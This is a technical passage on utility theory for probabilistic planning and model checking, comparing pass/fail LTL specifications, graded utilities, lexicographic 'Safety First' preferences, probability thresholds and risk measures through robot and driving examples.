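In their example, one policy succeeds with probability 0.90 at an average cost of 1,000, and another succeeds with probability 0.89 at an average cost of 1. If u has a range of 1, any K above 89 guarantees that the 0.90 policy has the higher expected utility, whatever the costs, because 0.89/0.90 equals K/(1 + K) when K is 89. With K = 1, the 0.89 policy has the higher expected utility, about 1.78 against 0.90, if a cost of 1 is negligible and a cost of 1,000 is practically the worst possible. No value of K guarantees that the more probable policy is preferred in every problem. For probabilities of 0.900 and 0.899, the guarantee requires K to be at least 899.

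Freire and Delgado tested GUBS on a river 5 cells wide and 100 long, counting the banks, with a bridge at the top and a waterfall at the bottom. The swimmer starts near the waterfall, and the goal is on the opposite bank. Each step adds 1 to the cost C. Steps on land always succeed, but in the water the current carries the swimmer towards the waterfall with probability 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. They used u(C) = e^(−0.1C) and 83 values of K from 0 to 30. With K = 1, the best policy reached the goal with probability above 0.96 in all three currents. The bridge route, which has a total cost of 201 and never fails, was optimal only in the strongest current.

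In that current, GUBS reached the goal less often for the same average cost than two simpler methods, one with a fixed penalty for giving up and one that discounts future costs. Freire and Delgado blame the risk aversion of their utility function, but the function is risk-seeking about cost. An even chance of a cost of 0 or 40 has an expected utility of 0.51, while a certain cost of 20 has a utility of 0.14. The results improved when they made the function flatter.

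Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019), in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, found exact optimal policies for a harder river, where each step along the bank carries a 1% chance of falling in. They used K = 1 and compared GUBS with a planner that puts the chance of success first.

| River length | Success first: probability, average cost | GUBS: probability, average cost |
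|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.921, 47.8 | 0.917, 38.7 |
| 100 | 0.961, 94.0 | 0.959, 61.6 |

The costs are averages over successful runs. On the longer river, giving up 0.2 percentage points of success cut the average cost by a third. That trade is probably worthwhile if failure means a lost parcel. If it means the swimmer drowns, saving 32 steps does not come close to justifying one extra death in 500 crossings, and K = 1 is far too low.

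### Formulas with values between 0 and 1

GUBS grades a single goal. *Formally Reasoning About Quality* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2016) grades requirements with the structure of a temporal formula by giving formulas values between 0 and 1. In its logic, LTL[F], a proposition has value 1 in a state where it holds and 0 elsewhere. Negation turns x into 1 − x, "and" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and "if x then y" takes the higher of 1 − x and y. G takes the lowest value over all steps, and F takes the highest. With these operators alone, every value is 0 or 1 and the logic is ordinary LTL. Intermediate values come from functions that the designer adds, such as the weighted average x ⊕ y = ¾x + ¼y.

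Their example G(*req* → (*grant* ⊕ X *grant*)) is for a system that should grant each request at once and keep the grant for two steps. One possible run has requests at steps 0 and 3, and grants at steps 0, 1 and 3.

- At step 0, the system grants the request and the grant is still there at step 1, so the value is ¾ + ¼ = 1.
- At step 3, there is a grant but none at step 4, so the value is ¾.
- At every other step there is no request, so the implication has value 1.

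G takes the lowest of these, so the run has value ¾. If the second grant had come at step 4 instead of step 3, the value would be ¼, and with no second grant it would be 0. A run with one late grant has the same value as a run in which every grant is equally late, because G depends only on the worst step.

Averaging these values over runs makes sense only if they are vNM utilities. For ¾ to be the utility of a system that always stops its grants a step early, the designer would have to consider that system exactly as good as a ¾ chance of perfect service and a ¼ chance of worthless service. A designer who picks ¾ because it feels like "mostly fine" has not made that comparison.

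Designers who do want to maximise the average can use Almagor and Kupferman's method, which builds the system with the highest expected value when inputs are random. In the worst case this is no harder than building a system from an ordinary LTL formula. In one of their examples, a controller can replace a battery only at stations, which appear at random. Replacing it at step t out of k has value t/k, because early replacement is wasteful, and missing every station has value 0. Suppose k is 100 and each step is a station with probability 0.1. Replacing the battery at the first station gives an average value of about 0.10. Waiting until step 78 and then using the next station raises the average to 0.77, with a 9% chance of finding none. Under the pass/fail requirement "replace the battery at a station", the first station is the best choice, because delay adds to the risk of finding none.

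An LTL[F] formula has finitely many possible values, so LTL[F] suits grades better than waiting times. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman's *Discounting in LTL* (2014) adds versions of "eventually" and "until" whose value falls towards 0 with delay. If the value is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, docking at step 10 has value 0.35 and docking at step 11 has value 0.31, so there is no sudden drop at a deadline. However, combining discounting with averages makes model checking undecidable, so no program can solve every case.

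### Degrees of violation in driving

Road rules conflict so often that a car may have no way to satisfy them all. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, object that the satisfaction probability ignores how serious a violation is and when it happens. They score the risk of a policy by

R = E[Σ γᵗ c(zₜ)],

where zₜ is the state of the product of the model and the automaton at step t, c is a cost that is positive only in violating states, and γ is a discount factor, normally 0.8. Their planner tries to reach the target soon while keeping R within limits.

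Qi and colleagues tested their method in a driving simulator. In one scenario, a construction zone blocks the car's lane, and the specification forbids entering the construction zone, the pavement or the opposite lane. Every way past breaks the specification, so P(φ) is 0 for all of them. They assigned costs of 5 to the construction zone, 3 to the pavement and 1 to the opposite lane, and the car passed through the opposite lane. In another scenario, a pedestrian is crossing, and hitting the pedestrian costs 8. As the risk limit rose from 0.1 to 1 to 5, the car stopped closer to the crosswalk. With a limit of 10, above the cost of the collision, it hit the pedestrian.

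The discount factor is harder to defend as part of a utility. With γ = 0.8, a collision ten steps ahead counts for about a ninth as much as one now. Such discounting may be a fair model of a driver's attention, since a driver has time to react to a distant danger. But as a preference among runs, it implies that injuring someone a little later is much less bad than injuring them now.

Another way to grade violations is to use a rulebook, which is a set of rules, each with a violation score, and an order of priority among them. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) extends rulebooks to planning under uncertainty. In its example, a car travels at 15 metres per second while pedestrians walk on the pavement 25 metres ahead. One of them may step into the road, and some are more likely to do so if the car slows down, because they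 think it is letting them cross. The score for a collision is the square of the speed at impact.

| Manoeuvre | Chance of a collision | Score if it happens | Average collision score | Other rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.001 | 225 | 0.225 | None |
| Slow gently | 0.01 | 175 | 1.75 | Traffic flow |
| Brake hard | 0 | – | 0 | Traffic flow, comfort |
| Move over one metre | 0 | – | 0 | Lane keeping |

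If a designer combined all four rules in one formula, keeping speed would satisfy it with probability 0.999, and the other manoeuvres would satisfy it with probability 0. The planner would then keep speed, even though moving over by a metre removes the risk of a collision.

In the rulebook, avoiding collisions comes first, then lane keeping, then traffic flow and comfort, neither of which outranks the other. For each rule, the designer also chooses a risk measure, which reduces the uncertain score to one number, and a limit below which all results count as equally acceptable. If the designer uses the average collision score and tolerates none, braking hard is best. If the designer also tolerates a one-metre deviation from the lane, moving over is best. If the designer accepts a collision probability of 0.001, keeping speed is best. If the designer considers the worst case and accepts a score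 between 175 and 225, slowing gently is best. Any of the four manoeuvres can therefore be best given the same facts and priorities.

A rulebook is not a utility function, because it can leave two options unranked and a higher rule can override any amount of damage to the rules below it. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that resembles a utility, in which a rule with m lower-priority rules has weight 2ᵐ. In an example with four rules, a collision has weight 8 and the others 4, 1 and 1, so a run with a collision is worse than a run that breaks all the others. But a planner that minimised the average weight of its violations would accept a 40% chance of a collision (average weight 3.2) to avoid a certain violation of the next rule (weight 4). As with GUBS, putting runs in the right order does not determine how to choose between gambles.

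Chang and colleagues wrote violation scores for 19 driving objectives and tested the scores and their rulebooks against a public dataset of human preferences between trajectories. They report that both align well with human judgments. A designer can adapt the order of priorities to the driving context, and must also choose how to score violations. For keeping clear of other vehicles, they consider both the largest shortfall in distance and the total shortfall. Using the largest shortfall is harsher on a single close pass, while using the total is harsher on a long series of minor ones, so the two scores can favour different trajectories.

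### What the extra detail costs

Graded utilities take more work to specify. With n goals, the model of Haddawy and Hanks needs two functions for each goal, at least one for resources, and n + 1 weights. An analyst obtains these by asking the client about gambles, such as how many tons delivered for certain would be as good as an even chance of four tons or nothing. A pass/fail formula avoids these questions, but it still sets utilities, because it assigns the same one to every violation. Rough answers are often enough. The dock robot's client can choose Careful over Fast without knowing whether a collision is worth −20 or −2,000.

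The best policy may also depend on the cost the system has already accumulated. In the river example, suppose K is 1 and u is e^(−0.1C). The traveller can swim, with a 0.9 chance of reaching the goal in one step, or walk and reach it for certain in 30 steps. At the start, swimming scores 1.71 and walking 1.05. After 50 steps, the cost utility is close to zero either way, so swimming scores 0.91 and walking 1.00. The best choice switches from swimming to walking after about 20 steps, so the planner has to store a choice for each level of past cost.

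Freire and colleagues prove that this dependence ends at some level of cost, which was 44 on their shorter river and 123 on the longer one. Policies that could change at only five well-chosen levels performed almost as well as the optimal policy. In pass/fail planning, the best policy for a formula with a deadline similarly depends on the time left.

Disputes over the numbers are a more serious problem. Qi and colleagues rely on experts to set the costs, although they suggest that planners could learn them from driving data. They chose the 8 for a pedestrian and the 5 for a construction zone in separate scenarios, but a car that used both would treat hitting a person as only 1.6 times as bad as driving into roadworks. If Careful were unavailable, the dock robot's choice between Fast and Parked would depend on whether a collision is worse than −24, and a hospital's managers and patients might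 well disagree about that.

A defender of pass/fail scoring can answer that a short formula is easier to agree on and to check. Managers and patients could accept "dock within 10 minutes and never hit anyone" without agreeing on how bad a collision is. There is some evidence against the claim about checking. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods, on specifications in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for real-valued measurements. Participants judged whether each specification would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a game of capture the flag. On average they were right 45% of the time. They tended to approve specifications, so they did better on valid ones and worse on invalid ones.

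Siu and colleagues did not test graded utilities, which may be even harder to check, especially if they are temporal formulas with numbers attached. Their result therefore undermines the claim that formulas are easy to audit, but not the claim that they are easier to audit than graded utilities. The point about agreement is stronger, though people who agree on the formula may still disagree about which violations are worse.

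The engineer can avoid much of the difficulty with the dock robot by reporting the probability of each kind of run. Anyone who disputes the −20 can then substitute another number and see whether the ranking changes.

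## Putting the requirement before everything else

Someone who disputes the −20 may refuse to replace it with any other number, on the grounds that no saving of time or money justifies a higher chance of hitting a person. A designer who holds this view compares policies by their chance of collision and considers anything else only when those chances are equal. This ordering is lexicographic, like that of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match.

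| Policy | Chance of no collision | Chance of timely arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 0.95 |
| Parked | 1 | 0 |
| Fast | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The order is now Careful, Parked, Fast, whereas P(φ) put Fast first and Parked last.

### Where continuity fails

This designer prefers docking on time to docking a minute late, and prefers either to a collision. Continuity then requires some p at which a lottery with probability p of docking on time and 1 − p of a collision is exactly as good as certainly docking a minute late. But the lottery is worse for any p below 1, because it risks a collision, and better when p equals 1, because docking on time is then certain. No p makes the two options equally good, so no real-valued utility function represents these preferences by its expected value.

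In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner worked out what remains of expected utility without continuity. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, state the theorem for finitely many outcomes. Preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if there are utility functions u₁, …, u_K such that A is at least as good as B exactly when the list of expected utilities

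(E[u₁], …, E[u_K])

is at least as high for A as for B in the lexicographic order. The first entry that differs decides. K is smaller than the number of outcomes, and if continuity also holds, one entry is enough.

The proof they sketch builds the entries one at a time.

1. Write each lottery as a list of probabilities. For every pair in which A is better than B, take the difference A − B.
2. By independence, adding these differences or multiplying them by positive numbers never produces zero. A plane through zero therefore exists with all of them on one side or on the plane itself.
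3. The direction perpendicular to the plane gives u₁. If A is better than B, then E[u₁] is at least as high for A.
4. The pairs that tie on u₁ have differences lying in the plane. Repeating the argument inside the plane gives u₂, and so on. Each round has fewer dimensions to work in, so the process ends.

Like an ordinary vNM utility, each entry can be rescaled and shifted without changing any ranking, but one can also add any multiple of an earlier entry to a later one. For the dock robot, adding 100 times the chance of no collision to the second entry changes no ranking, because the second entry matters only between policies with equal chances of no collision. The second entry therefore does not measure how bad a collision is.

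When there are infinitely many outcomes, as with the runs of most models, the list may have to be infinite. Nakamura (2000), in *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility*, observes that Hausner's method does not generally determine the list's length. A single number can also replace the list if utilities may be infinite. Herzberg (2009), in *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, proved this for infinitely good outcomes, citing military decisions in which winning the war justifies risking nearly everything. Similarly, a collision could have utility −I, where I is larger than every ordinary number. Pedersen and Alexander (2025), in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, extend the approach to a much wider class of preferences and note that von Neumann and Morgenstern had briefly considered lexicographic utility.

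### The Safety First axiom

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give a simple condition under which two entries suffice. They single out a catastrophic outcome o† and call every outcome that is not exactly as bad "safe". Their Safety First axiom holds if, for any lotteries p and q over safe outcomes and any ε > 0,

ε o† + (1 − ε) p is worse than q.

If avoiding catastrophe comes before everything else, any chance of catastrophe, however small, makes a lottery worse than every safe one. These preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence over all lotteries, but continuity only among safe ones.

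Any lottery consists of a probability α of safety and a lottery p over safe outcomes. Suppose another has a lower probability β of safety and a safe part q. Both lotteries contain at least a 1 − α chance of o†, and independence allows us to remove that shared part. What remains is p on one side and, on the other, a mixture of q and o† in which o† has probability (α − β)/α. By Safety First, p is better. If α and β are equal, independence leaves only p and q to compare. The resulting utility is (−1, 0) for the catastrophe and (0, u′) for a safe outcome, where u′ is an ordinary vNM utility. The expected utility of the whole lottery is

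(α − 1, α · E[u′ given safety]).

For the dock robot, let u′ be 1 for timely arrival and 0 for any other run without a collision. Careful then scores (0, 0.95), Parked (0, 0) and Fast (−0.04, 0.96). Blume and colleagues describe a similar, older example, in which an investor minimises the probability of bankruptcy and uses expected wealth only to choose between investments equally likely to end in bankruptcy.

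To extend the utility to a system that acts over time, Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom called memorylessness. Each event either leaves the agent's preferences about what follows unchanged or makes everything after it irrelevant. If e is an event of the first kind and τ is what follows, then

u(e · τ) = ( u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ)) · r(e) + γ(e) · u₂(τ) ),

where r(e) is a reward for the event and γ(e) is a positive multiplier on the future. The factor 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability that the rest of the run is safe. Suppose an event brings a reward of 5, the rest is safe with probability 0.9 and is then worth 10, and γ is 1. The rest has utility (−0.1, 9), so the whole has utility (−0.1, 0.9 × 5 + 9) = (−0.1, 13.5). The reward of 5 counts only in the 90% of cases in which no catastrophe follows.

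An unsafe event has utility (−1, 0) whatever comes after it, so a robot that has hit one person has no reason to avoid hitting another, and a gamble that may injure a hundred people can rank above one certain injury. Maximising P(φ) has the same problems. Hausner's theorem allows a better version, in which the first entry is minus the number of injuries and the second measures punctuality. This still gives safety absolute priority, but the robot now minimises the expected number of injuries.

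### Priorities and constraints

Engineers more often prioritise safety with a constrained MDP, in which a policy must maximise one expected quantity while keeping others within limits. Shakerinava and colleagues compare this approach with the lexicographic rule on a path-planning problem with a dangerous region. With a limit above zero, the best constrained path crosses the region because that route is shorter, but the best lexicographic path goes round it. With a limit of zero, both paths go round. If every path carried some risk, none would meet the zero limit, but the lexicographic rule would still select the safest.

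The best policy under a constraint may have to randomise. If the collision probability is limited to 0.02, the designers can toss a coin to choose between Fast and Careful, which meets the limit exactly and gives a 0.955 chance of timely arrival. Fast alone breaks the limit, and Careful alone is less likely to arrive on time. Constrained MDPs violate both independence and continuity, whereas lexicographic preferences violate only continuity. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that every finite lexicographic MDP has a single policy that is best from every starting state, never randomises and depends only on the current state.

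Their proof assumes that the multiplier on every entry is below 1, but Safety First gives the safety entry a multiplier of exactly 1. For avoiding collisions, the result still holds if γ(e) is always below 1, because a policy that never raises the minimum achievable risk achieves that minimum. The same reasoning fails when the first entry is the chance of reaching a goal, because a robot that can wait a minute without lowering its best chance of eventually docking could wait forever and never dock.

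### Goal first, cost second

Planning researchers have used a rule of the same form. In *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*, Teichteil-Königsbuch (2012) takes the policies with the highest probability of reaching the goal and picks the one with the lowest average cost over successful runs. The average excludes unsuccessful runs because the average cost over all runs may be infinite if some never reach the goal.

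In his example, two policies reach the goal with probability 0.95, with average costs of about 1.05 and 2.05 over successful runs. Another policy reaches it with probability 0.05 but collects a payment first, which gives it the lowest average cost over all runs, −0.9. Minimising that average selects the policy that nearly always fails, while the two-step rule selects the one with an average cost of about 1.05.

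This rule also fits Hausner's theorem. A run that reaches the goal at cost C gets utility (1, −C), and every other run gets (0, 0). Among policies with equal chances of success, the one with the lower average cost over successful runs is then preferred. Oddly, this utility ignores the cost of failed runs, so two policies with equal chances of success and equal average costs when they succeed tie, even if one burns ten times as much fuel when it fails.

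Which requirement comes first matters as much as giving it priority. If that requirement is φ, the rule still ranks Fast above Careful, regardless of their costs.

Freire and Delgado, who proposed the GUBS bonus as an alternative, prove that for any cost L and any probability δ > 0, there is a problem in which the rule selects a policy that costs over L more than another and improves the chance of success by less than δ. One such problem is a single choice between two actions. The first reaches the goal with probability 0.9 at a cost of 1, and the second, which the rule always selects, reaches it with probability 0.9 + δ/2 at a cost of L + 2.

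### The price of absolute priority

The same problem affects safety. Suppose engineers improve Fast until it hits someone on only one trip in a billion and arrives on time on all the others. Parked, which never delivers anything, still ranks higher, and it also ranks above Careful if Careful has the same risk. Two policies rarely have exactly the same risk in a realistic model, so punctuality would hardly ever affect the choice.

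A large finite penalty avoids this. If timely arrival has utility 1, a collision −1,000 and everything else 0, the order of the original three policies is still Careful, Parked, Fast. But the improved Fast now beats Parked, as it would with any collision risk below about one in a thousand. An absolute priority and a heavy penalty therefore differ mainly when risks are very small, where the absolute priority is hardest to defend. A hospital that runs any moving robot near people has accepted some risk of collision in return for deliveries, so a finite penalty describes its choices better than an absolute priority does.

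Defenders of Safety First can point out that every alternative has drawbacks too. Beckstead and Thomas's *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2020) shows that any theory of uncertain prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. Reckless theories recommend risking arbitrarily great gains for an arbitrarily small chance of something enormous, and timid theories, such as Safety First, recommend passing up arbitrarily great gains to prevent a tiny increase in risk. But this defence does not justify passing up ordinary deliveries to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk, since a theory can be timid about extreme cases and still accept that risk to make the deliveries.

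One way to soften the priority is to allow some slack. Shakerinava and colleagues cite an algorithm by Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib that lets each objective fall short of its best value by an agreed amount. Suppose three policies have collision probabilities of 0, 0.0008 and 0.0016, and chances of timely arrival of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. In pairwise comparisons with a slack of 0.001, the second policy beats the first and the third beats the second. But the first beats the third, whose extra risk exceeds the slack, so the choices form a cycle. Measuring slack from the safest available policy avoids the cycle and selects the second policy. However, removing the first policy then changes the choice to the third, even though the first was not chosen.

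Another reply is to require only that the risk stay below a fixed threshold, and a third is to treat very small risks as zero. But small risks add up. Designers who ignore any risk below one in a million would ignore a one-in-two-million risk of collision on each trip. Over a million such trips, the chance of at least one collision is about 39%. Whether the risk counts then depends on whether they assess one trip or a million.

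In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) argues that theories giving some reasons absolute priority are in danger of becoming irrelevant to decisions, absurdly demanding or paradoxical. A ban on collisions that applied only when a collision was certain would rarely matter. One that applied to every risk would keep the robot parked, and one that applied only above a cut-off probability would have the problem of the million trips.

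Stefánsson (2024) argues in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* that using lexicographic utilities to express caution about catastrophes permits cycles of choice, leads to paralysis, or gives extreme importance to the smallest difference in value possible in the context. The third problem could arise with the dock robot, because its designers have to decide how hard a contact must be to count as a collision. If the limit is 10 newtons, a push of 10.1 newtons is infinitely worse than a push of 9.9.

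Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where objectives cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be uncommon. They mention one possible use, keeping an AI system confined to a sandbox, a restricted environment for running it. Even there, the objection about tiny risks applies if every useful version of the system has some chance of escaping.

### Sure and almost-sure satisfaction

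Giving φ absolute priority still doesn't distinguish a policy that cannot fail from one that fails with probability zero. Suppose φ is F *heads*, "the coin eventually shows heads". One machine places the coin heads up, so every run satisfies φ. Another tosses a fair coin forever. It violates φ only if every toss lands tails, which has probability zero, like the endless failures in the task model, so P(φ) is 1 for both machines. The first machine satisfies φ surely and the second almost surely, meaning on all runs except a set of probability zero.

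Both machines meet the requirement P≥1 [F *heads*]. Ordinary model checking would reject the second, because it ignores probabilities and looks for any run that violates the formula. Lowering the utility of the all-tails run or adding more entries makes no difference, because that run has probability zero. Safety First penalises a catastrophe only if its probability is above zero.

A designer who prefers the first machine for this reason alone breaks continuity. A lottery between the first machine and certain failure is worse than the second machine if failure has any positive probability, and better if it has none. The designer also breaks independence, under which an even chance of getting either machine should be better than getting the second for certain, since the first is better than the second. But that lottery still allows an endless run of tails, so it satisfies φ only almost surely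 and ties with the second machine. Hausner's theorem therefore does not cover this preference.

A designer could keep independence by putting the levels into beliefs instead of utilities. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, allow some events to be infinitely less likely than others without being impossible, such as a die landing on an edge. The designer could put endless tails at a second level of belief and use that level to break ties. An even chance of the two machines would then rank between them, as independence requires. But an ordinary probabilistic model supplies only the first level, so the designer would have to add the second.

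For a fair coin, the distinction matters little, because the chance of 20 tails in a row is already below one in a million. It matters more if the tosses stand for something that isn't random, such as the moves of an opponent who can choose tails every time. The engineer can then model each toss as an open choice instead of a chance event. The lowest probability of F *heads* over all the opponent's policies is 0, and the model checker reports the failure.

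## Requirements stated as probability thresholds or risk measures

A hospital that finds absolute priority for safety too strict may still require that P(φ) be at least some number and leave everything else to the engineers. Model checkers routinely verify such requirements, but ranking policies by whether they meet a threshold conflicts with the vNM axioms. So does ranking them by several other scores that engineers and economists have proposed to represent caution.

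### A minimum probability

Suppose the threshold is 0.955. Fast meets it, with P(φ) = 0.96, while Careful (0.95) and Parked (0) miss it, so someone who cares only about meeting the threshold prefers Fast to Careful. Now suppose a fair coin toss decides whether the robot runs or stays parked. The mixture of Fast and Parked satisfies φ with probability 0.48, and the mixture of Careful and Parked does so with probability 0.475. Both miss the threshold, so this person is indifferent between them. This violates independence, which requires anyone who prefers Fast to Careful to prefer the first mixture to the second.

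Independence is the only axiom that fails. Any two policies can be compared, and the comparisons are transitive. Continuity holds trivially because there are only two levels of preference, so a lottery ranked between two others is always as good as one of them.

Such mixtures arise in practice. Suppose half of a hospital's robots satisfy φ with probability 0.99 and half with probability 0.92. For a patient assigned a robot at random, the probability is 0.955, so the fleet complies although half of its robots do not. New information can also change whether a robot complies. Suppose a robot satisfies φ with probability 1 when the corridors are clear and 0.91 when they are crowded, and the two conditions are equally likely. The robot complies when it sets out but no longer complies once it learns that the corridors are crowded, although the original calculation already allowed for that possibility.

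A designer can't reproduce a threshold by choosing suitable rewards either. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study reward functions that assign a number to each state and action, and score a policy by its expected discounted sum of rewards. They prove that no such function ranks policies by how many thresholds they meet, unless every policy meets the same thresholds. Except in degenerate cases, no such function can express the goal of maximising one reward while keeping another above a limit.

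Defenders of thresholds can reply that a threshold need not express a preference among policies. Suppose a regulator must either allow a robot or ban it. A ban has utility 0, a run that satisfies φ has utility 1, and a run that violates φ has utility −L. The expected utility of allowing the robot is P(φ) − L(1 − P(φ)), which is at least 0 exactly when

P(φ) ≥ L/(1 + L).

A regulator who obeys all the axioms and thinks a violation 19 times as bad as a success is good will therefore allow any robot that satisfies the specification with probability at least 0.95. A threshold of 0.955 corresponds to an L of about 21. The conflict with independence arises only if the regulator uses the verdict to compare designs, treating 0.956 and 0.999 as equally good.

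Thresholds also help people divide up a decision. A hospital doesn't know what it would cost the manufacturer to raise P(φ), and the manufacturer doesn't know how bad the hospital considers a collision. Once they agree on a minimum, each can decide using the information it has. People who disagree about how bad a collision is can also share a minimum, just as they can share a formula, if it is high enough for the most cautious of them. But the minimum gives a manufacturer no reason to exceed it. If a design reaches P(φ) = 0.99, the manufacturer can give up 0.035 of that probability for a faster robot and still comply.

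Bounds on failure probabilities can also be added. If three components each fail with probability at most 0.015, the chance that any of them fails is at most 0.045, however the failures are related, so the whole system succeeds with probability at least 0.955. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) applies this to chains of AI agents, such as one that retrieves statistics and another that writes a script to plot them. Each agent has a loss that measures how badly it violates a requirement, for instance how much information it invents, and the loss of a chain is the largest loss in it. Its algorithm divides a total risk budget among the agents and looks for the chain with the lowest loss level that is exceeded with probability at most the budget. The running time grows polynomially with the number of agents, although the number of possible chains can grow exponentially.

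### Thresholds inside formulas

PCTL allows a threshold inside another formula, and this can make the score of a single policy depend on when chance events happen. Suppose a robot moves from the entrance of a building to the lobby. From there it can go out through the exit or into a storeroom with no way back. The requirement is that, once the robot has taken its first step, it has at least an even chance of eventually leaving:

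X P≥0.5 [F *exit*].

The table shows the probability that each policy satisfies this, with the inner threshold applied to the policy that the robot is actually following.

| Policy | Chance of leaving, seen from the lobby | Probability of meeting the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | 1 | 1 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin in the lobby | 0.5 | 1 |
| Toss a coin at the entrance and record the result | 1 or 0, equally likely | 0.5 |

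Leave always produces one run, and Stay always produces another. Any utility that assigns 1 to the Leave run and 0 to the Stay run gives the coin toss in the lobby an expected value of 0.5. The nested formula gives the toss a score of 1, because the robot in the lobby has exactly the required chance of leaving. No utility over runs can therefore reproduce these scores. Tossing the coin a step earlier halves the score without changing the robot's chance of ending up in each place.

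The scores make sense for someone who values having a chance as well as the outcome. For example, a prisoner might value a fair hearing even if it ends in a conviction. But a designer who only wants the robot out of the building has no reason to think that being in the lobby with a 50% chance of leaving is as good as leaving.

"The exit stays reachable" can also mean that the robot *could* leave if it tried, whatever it is going to do. A formula for this reading is

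G ¬P<0.5 [F *exit*],

with the inner part true in a state if at least one policy reaches the exit from there with probability 0.5 or more. Under this reading, the lobby passes, the storeroom fails, and the coin toss in the lobby scores 0.5, as expected utility requires. The inner formula no longer depends on the policy. A model checker can find all the states in which it is true, label them *can-exit*, and replace the requirement with G *can-exit*, which is ordinary LTL.

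Skalse and Abate call requirements about what is possible "modal" tasks. Their example is an instruction always to be *able* to return to the starting state. They point out that LTL cannot express such an instruction directly, because its formulas describe only what happens in a run. Suppose a robot enters a kitchen and stays there. It can still return if the door opens from the inside, but not if the door has locked behind it. The run can be the same in both cases, so no function of the run alone gives the right answer in both.

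They prove a general version of this. In any one environment with known transition probabilities, some ordinary reward function ranks the policies exactly as the modal task does. But no single reward function does so in every environment, unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible. They consider the first half of little practical help, since someone would have to list all the states from which return is possible, and learning by trial and error is meant to avoid needing such detailed knowledge. This is a fair objection in reinforcement learning, but it matters much less in model checking, where an engineer supplies the model anyway and the program computes the list.

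Modal requirements may also be safer than ordinary ones when the model is inaccurate. Skalse and Abate suggest telling a system trained in simulation to avoid risky states as well as unsafe ones, because the simulation may underestimate how easily a risky state leads to an unsafe one. But the labels come from the same simulation, so a door that it wrongly shows as unlocked would mislead the robot under either instruction.

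Thresholds can also apply to a robot's estimate of its own position. Han, Verhagen and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming*, plan for robots that estimate their position from noisy measurements. Their specifications use temporal operators to combine statements such as "the robot is clear of the wall with probability at least 0.95". In simulations, their planner sent the robot on detours through areas where its sensors worked well, although the objective didn't reward collecting information. A plan that meets this threshold at each of 20 steps can still fail more often than not, because small risks add up here too.

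### Risk measures

A risk measure reduces a whole distribution of losses to one number. Three common ones are:

- **Value-at-risk** at 5%: the smallest loss level that a run stays at or below with probability at least 0.95.
- **Conditional value-at-risk** (CVaR) at 5%: the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.
- **The entropic risk measure**: (1/β) ln E[exp(βZ)], where Z is the loss and β is a positive number. It is close to the average loss when β is near 0, and large losses count for more as β rises.

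*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lists value-at-risk, CVaR and the entropic risk measure among the "law-invariant" measures, which depend only on the probability distribution of the loss. If a violation has loss 1 and satisfaction has loss 0, that distribution depends only on the chance of failure, f = 1 − P(φ). Value-at-risk at 5% is 0 if f is at most 0.05 and 1 otherwise, so requiring it to be 0 is the same as requiring P(φ) ≥ 0.95. CVaR at 5% is min(1, f/0.05), and the entropic measure is (1/β) ln(1 + f(exp(β) − 1)). None of these measures decreases as f rises, so none can reverse a ranking by P(φ).

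| Policy | f | Value-at-risk, 5% | CVaR, 5% | Entropic, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.04 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.066 |
| Careful | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.082 |
| Parked | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

However, value-at-risk and CVaR can create ties. CVaR ranks Careful and Parked equally, because once the failure rate reaches 5%, the worst 5% of cases are all failures. Replacing P(φ) with a risk measure does not make a planner more careful about collisions if the loss is the same for a collision and a late arrival.

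The order can change when losses are graded. For the client who rated a collision at −20, the losses are 0 for docking on time, 0.2 for docking late, 1 for never moving and 21 for a collision.

| Policy | Average loss | Value-at-risk, 5% | CVaR, 5% | Entropic, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.01 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Fast | 0.84 | 0 | 16.8 | 2.52 |
| Parked | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The worst 5% of cases under Fast are the 4% that end in a collision and another 1% that go well, so their average loss is 0.04 × 21/0.05 = 16.8. Under Careful, the worst 5% are all late arrivals. But the plain average already ranks Careful first, so the grades, not the risk measure, reverse the order given by P(φ). CVaR and the entropic measure instead change the comparison between Fast and Parked. Value-at-risk ignores the collisions under Fast because they make up less than 5% of cases. With a 4.5% cutoff,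 it would rank Fast above Careful, with scores of 0 and 0.2 respectively.

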